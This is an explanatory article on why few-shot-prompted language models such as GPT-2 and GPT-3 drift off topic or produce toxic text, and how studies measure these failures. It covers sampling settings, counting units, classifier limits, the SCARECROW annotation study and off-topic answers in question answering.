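# Off-topic drift and offensive output in few-shot-prompted language models: causes and measured rates

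## How a model continues a prompt, and how failures are counted

A large language model estimates how probable each possible next piece of a text is, and generates new text by repeatedly using those estimates to choose the next piece. The user supplies the opening text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. The continuation is usually fluent and relevant, but sometimes it drifts off topic, and sometimes it contains insults, slurs or sexual remarks that nothing in the prompt called for. Researchers made most of the direct measurements of these two failures between 2020 and 2024, using models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which newer models have since replaced. The published rates range from about 2% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

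### One token at a time

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example "This is preposterous!", which might split into six tokens, three of them pieces of "preposterous". A model's vocabulary generally holds 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. Given a text, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

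A model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text. This repeats with the longer text until an end marker is picked or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens generated before it.

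This loop never corrects earlier tokens. If the model samples a word about dentists while writing an article about dogs, that word becomes part of the context and makes further dental words more probable, so one off-topic word can lead to a whole paragraph about dentists.

How a model continues a prompt depends on its training. A base model is trained only to predict the next token of existing text, and the models in Chang and Bergen's survey were trained on between roughly 5 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. An instruction-tuned model starts as a base model and is trained further to answer requests and avoid unwanted content. This further training uses human-written examples of good responses, and often also reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from a prediction of which responses people would prefer. A base model treats a request as more text to continue, so it may follow a question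 with an answer or with another question, since web pages contain many lists of questions. Older results reported for GPT-3 may come from either kind of model, because the name covers both. The version davinci is a base model, as Chang and Bergen note, whereas text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were instruction-tuned.

One way to get a base model to do a particular task is to put a few worked examples into the prompt, which makes it a few-shot prompt. Here is a short one with two examples and a new case:

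> Headline: Council approves riverside cycle path
> Opening sentence: The city council voted on Tuesday to build a cycle path along the river.
>
> Headline: Bakery wins regional prize
> Opening sentence: A family bakery in the old town has won this year's regional bread prize.
>
> Headline: Library extends its opening hours
> Opening sentence:

The examples do not change the model's parameters. They work only through the context, by making one sentence of calm local news about a library far more probable than it would otherwise be. After that sentence, a very likely next line is a fourth headline that the model makes up, so whoever runs the experiment has to cut the text off. A zero-shot prompt would contain only the last two lines, or an instruction, and would leave the topic more open because it is so short.

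### Choosing from the probabilities

The model outputs a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A separate step picks a token from that distribution, and the person running the model controls this step through a few settings. To compare these settings, suppose the next token has only three candidates. One stays on topic and has probability 0.90, one leaves the topic and has probability 0.09, and one is offensive and has probability 0.01.

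Temperature, T, divides the raw scores before they become probabilities. With u(t) for the raw score of token t, and the sum running over every token s in the vocabulary, the formula that Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, use for it is:

P(t) = exp(u(t) / T) / Σ exp(u(s) / T)

This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three candidates become 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001, which rescale to about 0.990, 0.010 and 0.0001. At T = 1.5 the rescaled probabilities are about 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. The offensive token is then about four times as likely as at T = 1, although the model is the same. As T approaches 0, the procedure becomes greedy selection (argmax), which always takes the most probable token.

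Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, so the size of the set varies from one step to the next. Both then share out the whole probability among the survivors:

P′(t) = P(t) / S if t is in the set, and 0 otherwise

where S is the sum of P over the set. In the toy case a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first two candidates, whose probabilities sum to 0.99, and removes the offensive one altogether. A top-k of 2 does the same.

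The frequency penalty works against repetition. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, write it as a deduction from the raw score:

u(t) ← u(t) − α · c(t)

Here c(t) is the number of times token t has already appeared in the continuation, and α is the strength of the penalty. If the on-topic token has already appeared twice and α is 1, its score falls by 2, and the toy probabilities shift to about 0.55, 0.41 and 0.05. This example exaggerates the effect, since real topics have many words and penalizing one mostly raises the probability of the others. But it shows that a setting meant to stop repetition also moves probability toward off-topic tokens.

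| Setting | Stays on topic | Leaves the topic | Offends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (T = 1) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Top-p of 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency penalty of 1, on-topic token used twice | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Temperature and top-p also interact. At T = 2 the three probabilities are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The first two now sum to less than 0.95, so if the software applies temperature before top-p, a top-p of 0.95 no longer removes the offensive token.

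Small probabilities add up over a continuation. If the offensive token had a chance of 0.01 at each of 20 positions, the chance of it appearing at least once would be about 18%. At T = 0.5 that chance would be about 0.2%, and at T = 1.5 about 55%. In real text, however, the distribution changes from position to position. For drift, feedback through the context probably matters more than the first off-topic token. If each off-topic token is followed by another with probability 0.9, the average off-topic run lasts ten tokens, compared with barely more than one if the probability stays at 0.09.

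The toy case simplifies in two more ways. It treats offensiveness as a property of individual tokens, although a whole sentence can be insulting without containing a rude word. It also puts the offensive candidate at the bottom of the distribution. Xu and colleagues found that such tokens mostly lie there for ordinary prompts, but an offensive prompt can raise them to the top, where cutting off the tail does not remove them.

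### What counts as drift and what counts as offensive

Off-topic drift is a continuation, or part of one, that is unrelated to the prompt or leaves its subject. The nearest category in the literature is Off-Prompt, one of ten labels in Dou and colleagues' SCARECROW scheme for marking problems in generated news text. In one of their examples, the prompt is about dogs being the new kids. The continuation begins with Americans' happiness with dogs, drifts off topic in a sentence about how few people visit the dentist every year, and then returns to dog owners.

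Off-Prompt is somewhat broader than drift, though, because it also includes text that stays on topic but contradicts the prompt. An example is a prompt about record economic growth in China followed by a continuation in which the Chinese economy shrank by 10%. The Off-Prompt rate is therefore, if anything, slightly higher than the rate of drift.

Offensive output is a continuation that readers or a classifier judge insulting, hateful, obscene or sexually inappropriate. Much of the research uses the narrower term "toxicity", as defined by the Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. By Perspective's definition, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. Toxicity differs from hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, and a score for one is a poor substitute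 for a score for the other. Offensive output and off-topic drift can each occur without the other, since a continuation can insult the person the prompt is about or change the subject politely.

Three other defects are easy to confuse with drift but can occur in text that stays on topic. The SCARECROW scheme has a label and an example for each. A factual error is a false statement, such as the claim that Justin Trudeau is the prime minister of Japan. Repetition is saying the same thing twice, as in merchants who worry about poor service or service that is bad. Incoherence is text that is grammatical but makes no sense, such as a sentence about a mother serving cheese toast for the first time after her husband has drawn a map of it on her own slice.

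A low rate for one defect can be a side effect of a high rate for another. Annotators give each marked passage exactly one label, though passages may overlap, and a text has to make some sense before anyone can say that it changed the subject. Similarly, Dou and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small, the weakest model they tested, scored well on self-contradiction, which they attribute to its text often being too incoherent to contradict itself.

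### Replies, prompts and tokens

The same output can have several correct failure rates, depending on whether failures are counted by continuation, token or prompt. For example, a model might write 25 continuations of each of 100 prompts, with 100 tokens in every continuation. If 50 of the 2,500 continuations contain a five-token insult, the failure rate is 2% by continuation and 0.1% by token. The rate by prompt, meaning the share of prompts with at least one bad continuation, is 50% if the insults fall on 50 different prompts and 2% if two prompts produce all of them.

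Studies count failures by prompt, by continuation or by token. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known measure of offensive output, the toxicity probability. It sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and reported the share of prompts for which at least one scored 0.5 or more on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. It also reported the expected maximum toxicity, the highest score among the 25 averaged over prompts, which measures how bad the worst case is rather than how often failures occur. The main measure in the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a benchmark from Stanford, is the toxic fraction, the share of single continuations that the classifier flags. For drift, Dou and colleagues used span coverage, the average share of a text's tokens that annotators mark with a given error. Span coverage is the same whether one paragraph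 in ten is wholly off topic or all ten stray for a tenth of their length.

A simple formula connects the count by continuation with the count by prompt. If each continuation of a prompt fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in k continuations is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here k is the number of samples, unrelated to the k in top-k sampling. If each sample has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance that at least one is toxic is 4.9% with five samples, 22% with 25, and 63% with 100. A toxicity probability therefore means little without its k. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model, notes that this probability can only rise as k grows.

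The formula assumes that the samples are independent and that p is the same for each. This is reasonable for repeated draws from one model with one prompt and fixed settings. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, calls the assumption a practical approximation, because conditions on the provider's servers can make responses from a live service more alike than independent draws would be. The assumption fails completely under greedy selection, where all k continuations should be identical and extra samples add no information.

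The easier mistake is to use an average over many prompts as p. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows how large the resulting error can be. The study ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark through the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, with five responses per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The failures were unsafe responses to risky requests, not insults, but the arithmetic is the same. The share of failing responses was nearly identical in the two runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 (14%) to 1,554 (27%). If every prompt had the same 7.5% risk, the formula would give 32% after five responses and practically 100% after 150. The failures must therefore be concentrated in a minority of prompts, some of which fail often, while most prompts fail very rarely or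 never.

The same check is possible, more roughly, for toxicity in GPT-2. A replication study, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 continuations scored above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues had found that 48% of non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation from GPT-2 in 25 attempts. Using the formula in reverse, 48% corresponds to 2.6% per continuation if all prompts are alike, and to a higher rate if they are not, so 4.2% is about what one would expect. The two experiments may differ in other ways, so this check shows only that their results could be compatible.

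### Same prompts, different protocols

Studies that use the same prompts and the same number of samples often measure different things. Gehman and colleagues' prompts became a standard test, and later teams adapted the procedure. Google's *GLaM* (2021) and the bilingual model paper *GLM-130B* (2022) allowed much longer continuations. *Whispering Experts* (2024), on reducing toxicity by intervening inside the network, kept the original length and unit but changed the classifier, because Jigsaw can alter the model behind Perspective without notice. All four studies drew 25 continuations per prompt.

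| Work | Sampling | Longest continuation | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | top-p of 0.9 | 20 tokens | share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation; average worst score |
| *GLaM* | top-k of 40, T = 1 | 100 tokens | how likely a continuation is to be toxic, set against the prompt's own toxicity |
| *GLM-130B* | top-p of 0.9 | 128 tokens | mean score over the 25, first complete sentence only |
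| *Whispering Experts* | top-k of 50, T = 1 | 20 tokens | share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, by another classifier |

Length alone could explain a large gap in failure rates, since a 100-token continuation has five times as many places for something to go wrong as a 20-token one. The GLM-130B team scored only the first complete sentence because Perspective's scores seemed to rise with sentence length.

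*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists the ways HELM departs further from the original protocol. HELM drew five continuations per prompt instead of 25, and it used Perspective's score for the first passage the service singled out instead of the score for the whole text. It set top-k to 1 by default, so on some providers' systems the five continuations were most likely identical. HELM then counted identical toxic continuations as one but still divided by five, so a model that gave the same toxic continuation five times would have a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt. Pozzobon and colleagues conclude that HELM's toxicity figures are not comparable with those of studies that followed the original protocol. There also seems to be no clear way to convert one into the other.

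### Annotators and classifiers

Researchers mostly use human annotators to measure drift. Dou and colleagues trained and tested crowd workers, then had each one mark the smallest stretch of text that contained a problem, name the type and explain the choice, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the paragraph. Individual annotators were usually right but missed many problems. When the team compared one annotator with the other nine who had read the same paragraph, the others supported 88% of what that annotator marked as Off-Prompt, but the annotator had marked only 31% of what the others had. The team therefore had ten people read every paragraph. Studies with one or two readers per text probably report lower rates for the same output.

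Researchers usually measure offensive output with a toxicity classifier, a program trained on comments that people have labelled, which gives any text a score from 0 to 1. It can score millions of continuations, and it agrees with human readers often but not always. The effect of its mistakes depends on the unit being counted. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless continuations adds about one percentage point to a rate per continuation, but by the formula above it would flag 22% of prompts at least once in 25 samples even if every sample were harmless.

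Perspective has been the default choice. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study it and found 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They criticize several features that directly affect the rates. The service scores each text in isolation, so a continuation gets the same score whatever the prompt was. It scored only the first 501 characters, perhaps 100 to 125 English tokens, and the published documentation did not mention this limit.

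Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated it. Hartmann and colleagues reply that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic, which is unlike any real body of text. Both can be right about the procedure, but the second point matters more for the rates here. Where toxic text is rare, a score of 0.5 overstates the chance that a text is toxic, and the usual threshold of 0.5 is a convention.

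Perspective also changed while researchers were using it. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. They also rescored HELM's stored continuations, and OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place among 37 models on the toxic fraction. Two toxicity rates from different years can therefore differ because of the models, the protocol or the version of Perspective. Users could not rescore text with an older version to find out which, because Jigsaw never let them use one.

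The service will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old output with any version of it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so later researchers can compare a replacement classifier's scores with the originals.

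## Off-topic passages in GPT-3's news articles

Dou and colleagues' measurement of off-topic drift in GPT-2 and GPT-3 is probably the most detailed. They gave each model the first sentence of a news article, with no worked examples, and had readers mark everything wrong with the paragraph it wrote next. Because the models had only that sentence to guide them, the results are a useful baseline for judging how worked examples affect drift.

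### The experiment

The opening sentences came from news articles of January 2020 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. GPT-3's training text included Common Crawl pages from 2016 to 2019, so using articles from 2020 reduced the risk that the model would copy the real continuation. The team used no articles from after January because COVID-19, which was missing from the models' training text, began to dominate the news in February.

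Each continuation was a single paragraph. The team cut it at the first sentence ending after 80 tokens, and sampled a new continuation if there was no such ending by 145 tokens. For comparison, the team took the text that followed the opening sentence in the real article and cut it the same way.

GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 differ greatly in their number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. The fourth model, Grover, has the same design and size as GPT-2 XL, but its developers trained it on news articles. Comparing those two shows whether training on news helps. To compare the models, the team ran all four at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.96, with no frequency penalty.

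The readers were crowd workers who were paid $40 to take a training course with a test. Only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 went on to the real task, which paid $3.50 per paragraph. The median reading took about three and a half minutes. Ten workers read each paragraph, and the study collected 41,862 marks on 1,308 paragraphs. About three quarters of the paragraphs came from GPT-3, because the team also tested that model under 13 other combinations of settings.

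| Source of the text | Parameters | Paragraphs | Marks per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 81 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 81 | 3.8 |
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 80 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 206 | 3.0 |
| Human writers | | 79 | 2.9 |

The last column divides the published number of marks by the number of readings, where a reading is one person reading one paragraph. The totals include two labels that do not stand for errors: "Needs Google", for a claim that a reader would have to look up, and "Technical Jargon", for a term that requires expertise. Human writers received more of these marks than any model because real news is full of names and figures, so the totals make GPT-3 look almost as good as the journalists.

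### How much GPT-3 drifted

Off-Prompt was the most common real error in GPT-3's text at the standard settings. To see how stable their counts were, Dou and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 GPT-3 paragraphs at random and counted the marks. The ten readers together made an average of 167 Off-Prompt marks per 50 paragraphs, compared with 126 for grammar and usage, 115 for repetition and 97 for incoherence. Off-Prompt accounted for about 27% of the error marks. The Off-Prompt count typically varied by about 23 between draws, so its lead over the other errors is fairly solid.

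These 167 marks come from 500 readings, about one for every three. This ratio is not the share of paragraphs that drifted, because several readers often marked the same passage and one reader could mark two passages in a paragraph.

One of the study's examples shows how drift can happen in small steps. The opening sentence was about the long-rumoured Apple car becoming a reality. GPT-3 began with Apple's talks with manufacturers, then moved to CarPlay, Apple's software for car dashboards, and ended with what looks like a heading for Apple's 2015 developer conference and a remark about Mondays. The researchers marked the CarPlay passage as Off-Prompt because it was about cars but not the Apple car, and they marked the ending as Off-Prompt because it changed the subject.

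Larger models did not reliably stay closer to the opening sentence. GPT-2 Small wrote far more off-topic and incoherent text than the others, so some of the early growth in size helped. But GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and Grover, and its Off-Prompt span coverage was not clearly better than theirs. When the team counted marks instead of tokens, the improvement was barely perceptible. Human writers did better than all four models. Factual and commonsense errors, by contrast, kept falling with GPT-3.

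Off-Prompt was the leading error in most of GPT-3's news topics, but repetition took up more of the text in history and nature articles.

### Drift against repetition

Sampling settings changed GPT-3's error rates more than the researchers expected. They tested temperatures of 0 (greedy selection), 0.4, 0.7 and 1 with top-p held at 0.96, and top-p values of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.96 with temperature held at 1. Without a frequency penalty, Off-Prompt errors became more common as temperature and top-p rose, while repetition became less common.

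Both effects come from how the setting changes the model's choice of words. At low settings the model keeps to the few most probable tokens, which often include words it has just used, so the text stays on its subject but starts to repeat itself. *Scarecrow*, the project's website, includes a demonstration paragraph about a police search for someone called Luke. Sentence after sentence reports that the police suspended the search at around 9 p.m. or resumed it at 7 a.m., from Thursday to Sunday, adding almost no new information. Higher settings let the model choose less probable words, which breaks the loop, but some of those words lead to another subject.

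In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text as a whole produced badly degenerate writing, even from a large version of GPT-2. Language models give well-formed text high probabilities, but the most probable long texts are often generic and repetitive. Lowering the temperature to stop drift therefore makes repetition more likely.

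The frequency penalty, which discourages the reuse of words, changes this balance. Dou and colleagues found that, at every temperature and top-p they tried, a penalty of 1 lowered the share of tokens that readers marked with any real error. Adding the penalty changed greedy selection from the worst GPT-3 setting, worse overall than GPT-2 XL, to the best, with about as few apparent errors as human text.

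Without the penalty, more random sampling gave fewer errors overall, because low-randomness settings caused so much repetition. The penalty also reversed this pattern, so that the least random settings gave the fewest errors, probably because it removes most of their repetition and they already had little drift.

The study's published totals also show the reversal, but with a complication. The figures below are marks per reading, calculated first as before and then with the labels for jargon and for claims to look up included.

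| GPT-3 setting | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Temperature 0.4, top-p 0.96 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.96 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.96 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

At the two most random settings, readers made more marks with the penalty than without it, even though real errors covered less of the text. A model that cannot easily reuse its words may bring in new names and figures, which readers mark as claims to look up. Alternatively, several short errors may have replaced long repetitive passages. Either way, the penalty looks most useful when sampling is not very random.

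The penalty should in principle also increase drift, but it is harder to tell whether it does. Dou and colleagues reported how temperature and top-p affected Off-Prompt errors only for text generated without the penalty. They also compared human text with GPT-3's text at their best setting, which was greedy selection with the penalty. The largest differences were more repetition in GPT-3's text and more grammar errors in the human text. If the penalty had caused a lot of drift at that setting, Off-Prompt errors should also have been among the largest differences.

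### One opening sentence, several kinds of document

Some of GPT-3's departures had little to do with random sampling. One news article opened by asking whether the reader would prefer being outdoors to sitting inside with ringing phones. GPT-3 continued by asking whether the reader could leave work at work, cover holidays, prioritize tasks and take over a social media strategy at short notice. Dou and colleagues said the continuation was not literally off-prompt, since the questions are still about work. But it was out of place in a study where the other continuations were articles.

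The opening sentence could begin a feature about outdoor jobs or be the first item in a career quiz. Someone who knows that it comes from a news site would expect the feature, but GPT-3 had only the sentence, and a base model continues whatever kind of document the text so far makes probable.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, makes this more exact. Suppose that there are only two possibilities, an article and a list of questions. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the prompt, an article is nine times as probable as a list. A question like the one about working outdoors opens 5% of articles and 60% of lists. The odds of an article after the prompt are then

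odds = (0.90 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.60) = 9 × 1/12 = 0.75

Odds of 0.75 to 1 correspond to a probability of 43%, so a model that had learned these frequencies perfectly from its training text would still write a list of questions 57% of the time.

Suppose two worked examples come before the sentence, each an opening question followed by a paragraph of ordinary article text. If each example is ten times as probable in a document made of articles as in one made of question lists, it multiplies by 10 the odds that the document is made of articles.

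| Examples in the prompt | Odds of an article | Probability of an article | Probability of a question list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 43% | 57% |
| One | 7.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Two | 75 | 98.7% | 1.3% |

The result depends on how well the examples separate the two kinds of document. If each example were only twice as probable among articles as among the other kind, two examples would raise the probability of an article to 75%. Examples that fit both kinds equally well would not change the probability, however many there were. Two questions without their articles would lower it, since they look like the start of a quiz.

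Lowering the temperature would not solve this problem, because it suppresses the less probable continuations, and here the unwanted continuation is the more probable one. If the first token settled which kind of document the model writes, a temperature of 0.5 would square the odds of an article, from 0.75 to about 0.56, and reduce its probability to 36%. Greedy selection would produce the list every time.

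### Examples as evidence about the document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) generalized this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept that governs how its text moves from one thing to the next. For example, short biographies often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model must infer the concept from the preceding text.

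The same ability can then handle a prompt. Given that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 completes a sentence about Marie Curie with "Polish". In the theory, the model averages over the concepts that could lie behind the prompt:

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, and the example above has only two, "article" and "list of questions". As the prompt gains examples, the second factor concentrates on the concept they share.

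There is a difficulty, because a prompt made of examples is an odd piece of text. A real biography does not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. These joins are improbable under the right concept too, so they can blur the evidence. The main result gives a condition under which the right concept still wins. Write θ* for the concept behind the examples and θ for any rival. The condition is

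Σ KL_j(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The sum runs over the tokens j of one example. Each Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how much evidence that token gives, on average, for θ* over θ. The two terms on the right bound the confusion from starting each example afresh and from the separator between examples. If the left side is larger for every rival, each rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples n, roughly as exp(n × r) with r negative. In the invented case, r is −ln 10, about −2.3 per example, so two examples divide the question list's weight relative to the article by 100.

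The theory also gives a reason to prefer long examples. Even when the condition fails because an alternative is too similar, the expected error falls as each example gets longer, since a whole paragraph provides more evidence than a short label.

Xie and colleagues tested the account on small models trained on an artificial dataset. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and this effect depended on the hidden concepts in the training text. As with large models, the order of the examples affected accuracy, and in some settings the small models did better with no examples.

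This theory is hard to apply to GPT-3. The proof assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution exactly and that each document comes from a simple random process called a hidden Markov model. Web pages are messier, and one page can hold an article, a quiz and an advertisement. The main result also concerns the single most probable next token as the number of examples grows without limit, whereas Dou and colleagues mostly sampled whole paragraphs after a prompt with no examples. And because the theory is based only on the training text, it cannot explain why larger models in the artificial tests learned better from examples even when they were no better at predicting that text.

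Later researchers disagree about how far the Bayesian description holds. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several accounts that extend it, including one that treats in-context learning as a form of topic modelling. But *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models in statistical prediction, cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian learner's present forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing one more observation. It seems safest to use Bayes' rule as a guide to which examples should help, without assuming that a model's probabilities will follow it exactly.

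The study of GPT-3's news articles cannot settle the matter either, because it did not vary the wording of the prompts. One of its authors said on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Just released a new framework/dataset for critiquing GPT-3 output*, that this was mainly because each extra prompt design would have multiplied the cost of annotation. Almost every prompt in the study was also different, which covered more kinds of news but left too few outputs from the same opening sentence to show whether a minority of ambiguous openings caused most of the drift. The working-outdoors case makes ambiguity a plausible cause, but the share of Off-Prompt errors due to ambiguity is unknown.

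### Readers also mark good text

Off-Prompt was the most common error in the human articles too. Journalists do not wander off their subject that often, so many of these marks must be false alarms or have some other explanation. One explanation is that web pages contain advertisements and links to other stories, which can land in the middle of a paragraph when a program reduces the page to plain text. Readers were quick to mark these interruptions, which were real but came from the formatting rather than the writing.

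GPT-3 learned from web pages of the same kind. Dou and colleagues noticed that it sometimes wrote "Which?" after a vague phrase, apparently because Wikipedia editors use that tag to ask for detail. The stray conference heading in the Apple paragraph may have a similar origin, in which case GPT-3 sometimes drifts because it accurately imitates cluttered training text.

One author rechecked 160 marks to estimate how many were justified. For each of eight error types, the sample included ten marks from human text and ten from GPT-3's best setting. After excluding formatting faults and weighting each type by how common it was, the team estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were justified, compared with 9% of those on human text.

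This changes the comparison between GPT-3 and the journalists. The two had looked about equal, so suppose each had received 100 error marks. GPT-3 would then have 48 real errors and 52 false marks, while the journalists would have 9 real errors and 91 false marks. GPT-3 would therefore have about five times as many real errors. Readers may expect to find something wrong in every paragraph and mark harmless passages when there is little to find.

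The two percentages cover all error types together, so neither is a false-alarm rate for drift. The recheck included only ten Off-Prompt marks from each source. If five of ten were justified, the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. The authors suspected that false alarms were more common for Off-Prompt than for other errors, but left that for further study.

The Off-Prompt labels remain in doubt despite high agreement between readers. The other nine readers backed most of what any one reader marked as Off-Prompt, but support from just one of them was enough to count as agreement. All ten also had the same training, so they could easily share a mistake, such as taking a reporter's background paragraph for a change of subject.

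False marks also weaken the finding that drift stopped decreasing as models grew. Dou and colleagues expected a larger share of the marks to be correct for GPT-2 than for GPT-3, because GPT-2's errors are more obvious. Suppose, hypothetically, that readers marked 10% of the tokens as Off-Prompt for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, but that 80% of the marks were correct for GPT-2 XL and only 50% for GPT-3. The true rates would be 8% and 5%, so GPT-3 would drift less even though the raw rates were equal. The finding that GPT-3 drifted more than human writers is more secure, since correcting for false marks would probably widen that gap.

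### Later annotation studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the Off-Prompt measurement on newer models. The closest is *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), in which professional copy-editors marked the features that make writing read as low-quality machine output. The texts included news articles by people and by Claude, GPT-4o and o1-pro, along with short answers to search queries. One label, Relevance, covers how well the content fits the task or prompt.

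The editors used the Relevance label on 69% of the documents in the set that all of them read. This figure is not a drift rate for newer models, because the set mixed human and machine writing, the articles averaged 871 words instead of one paragraph, and a single marked phrase was enough to count a document. The editors also agreed poorly on which documents deserved the label. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second statistic, better suited to very common labels, gave 0.24. The editors were paid professionals who had discussed the guidelines with each other, so relevance may be hard to judge once text is fluent.

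Hiring ten careful readers per paragraph is expensive, and a program could replace them if it made the same judgements. Dou and colleagues trained a classifier on their own data. Of the text it marked as Off-Prompt, 67% was correct by the readers' combined judgement, and it found 29% of what they had marked. It found about as much drift as a single human reader but wrongly marked more text.

Newer language models can do the marking without special training, with mixed results. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested several on errors in text generated from data, translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, but made mistakes at about the same rate as skilled crowd workers and cost much less. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reported less favourable results for GPT-4o, which made 258 and 298 marks on two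 sets of summaries where human annotators made between 144 and 176, and often gave nonsensical reasons. Even when any overlap with a human mark counted as a match, its precision was 14% to 21%.

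## Off-topic answers in question answering with examples in the prompt

A question restricts its possible answers much more than the first sentence of a news article restricts the next paragraph, so off-topic answers are easier to recognize. If someone asks which languages a person spoke, the name of a city is plainly the wrong kind of answer. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Dr3* that about a third of the wrong answers from a question-answering system with worked examples in its prompt were off-topic.

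The questions were multi-hop, meaning the answer depends on facts from more than one source. When asked which languages Sacagawea's son spoke, the model answered "Edinburgh", while the reference answer was French and English. For another question, about an artist's year of birth, the model answered 1967 instead of 1997, which Gao and colleagues counted as wrong but on-topic.

This standard differs from the one Dou and colleagues used for news articles, because an answer can give the wrong kind of information and still be close to the subject. Asked for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics, the model identified the man but answered "Los Angeles, California". That counts as off-topic, although a reader could work out the nationality from it. The count therefore includes some errors of this kind as well as answers that stray from the subject.

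### How often it happened

The questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets built largely from Wikipedia. For the first survey, the team sampled 500 cases, 100 for each combination of dataset, model, prompt and method, and labelled the answers by hand. The one-third estimate comes from this survey.

The main experiments all used text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, in September 2023. The method was a variant of the one introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions such as searches. In the variant, the model splits the question into sub-questions, searches Wikipedia for each, writes an intermediate conclusion and finally combines the conclusions. The prompt contained instructions and worked examples of the whole procedure. Gao and colleagues print one of these examples and refer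 readers to their code for the rest. They say that a separate prompt, used to revise a faulty plan, has six examples.

On HotpotQA, 31.0% of the answers matched the reference answer exactly, and expert labellers judged 23.1% of all answers off-topic. If only exact matches count as correct, off-topic answers made up 33% of the wrong answers (23.1 / 69.0). Under a more lenient test that accepts any answer containing the reference answer, 36.6% were correct, and off-topic answers made up 36% of the wrong ones.

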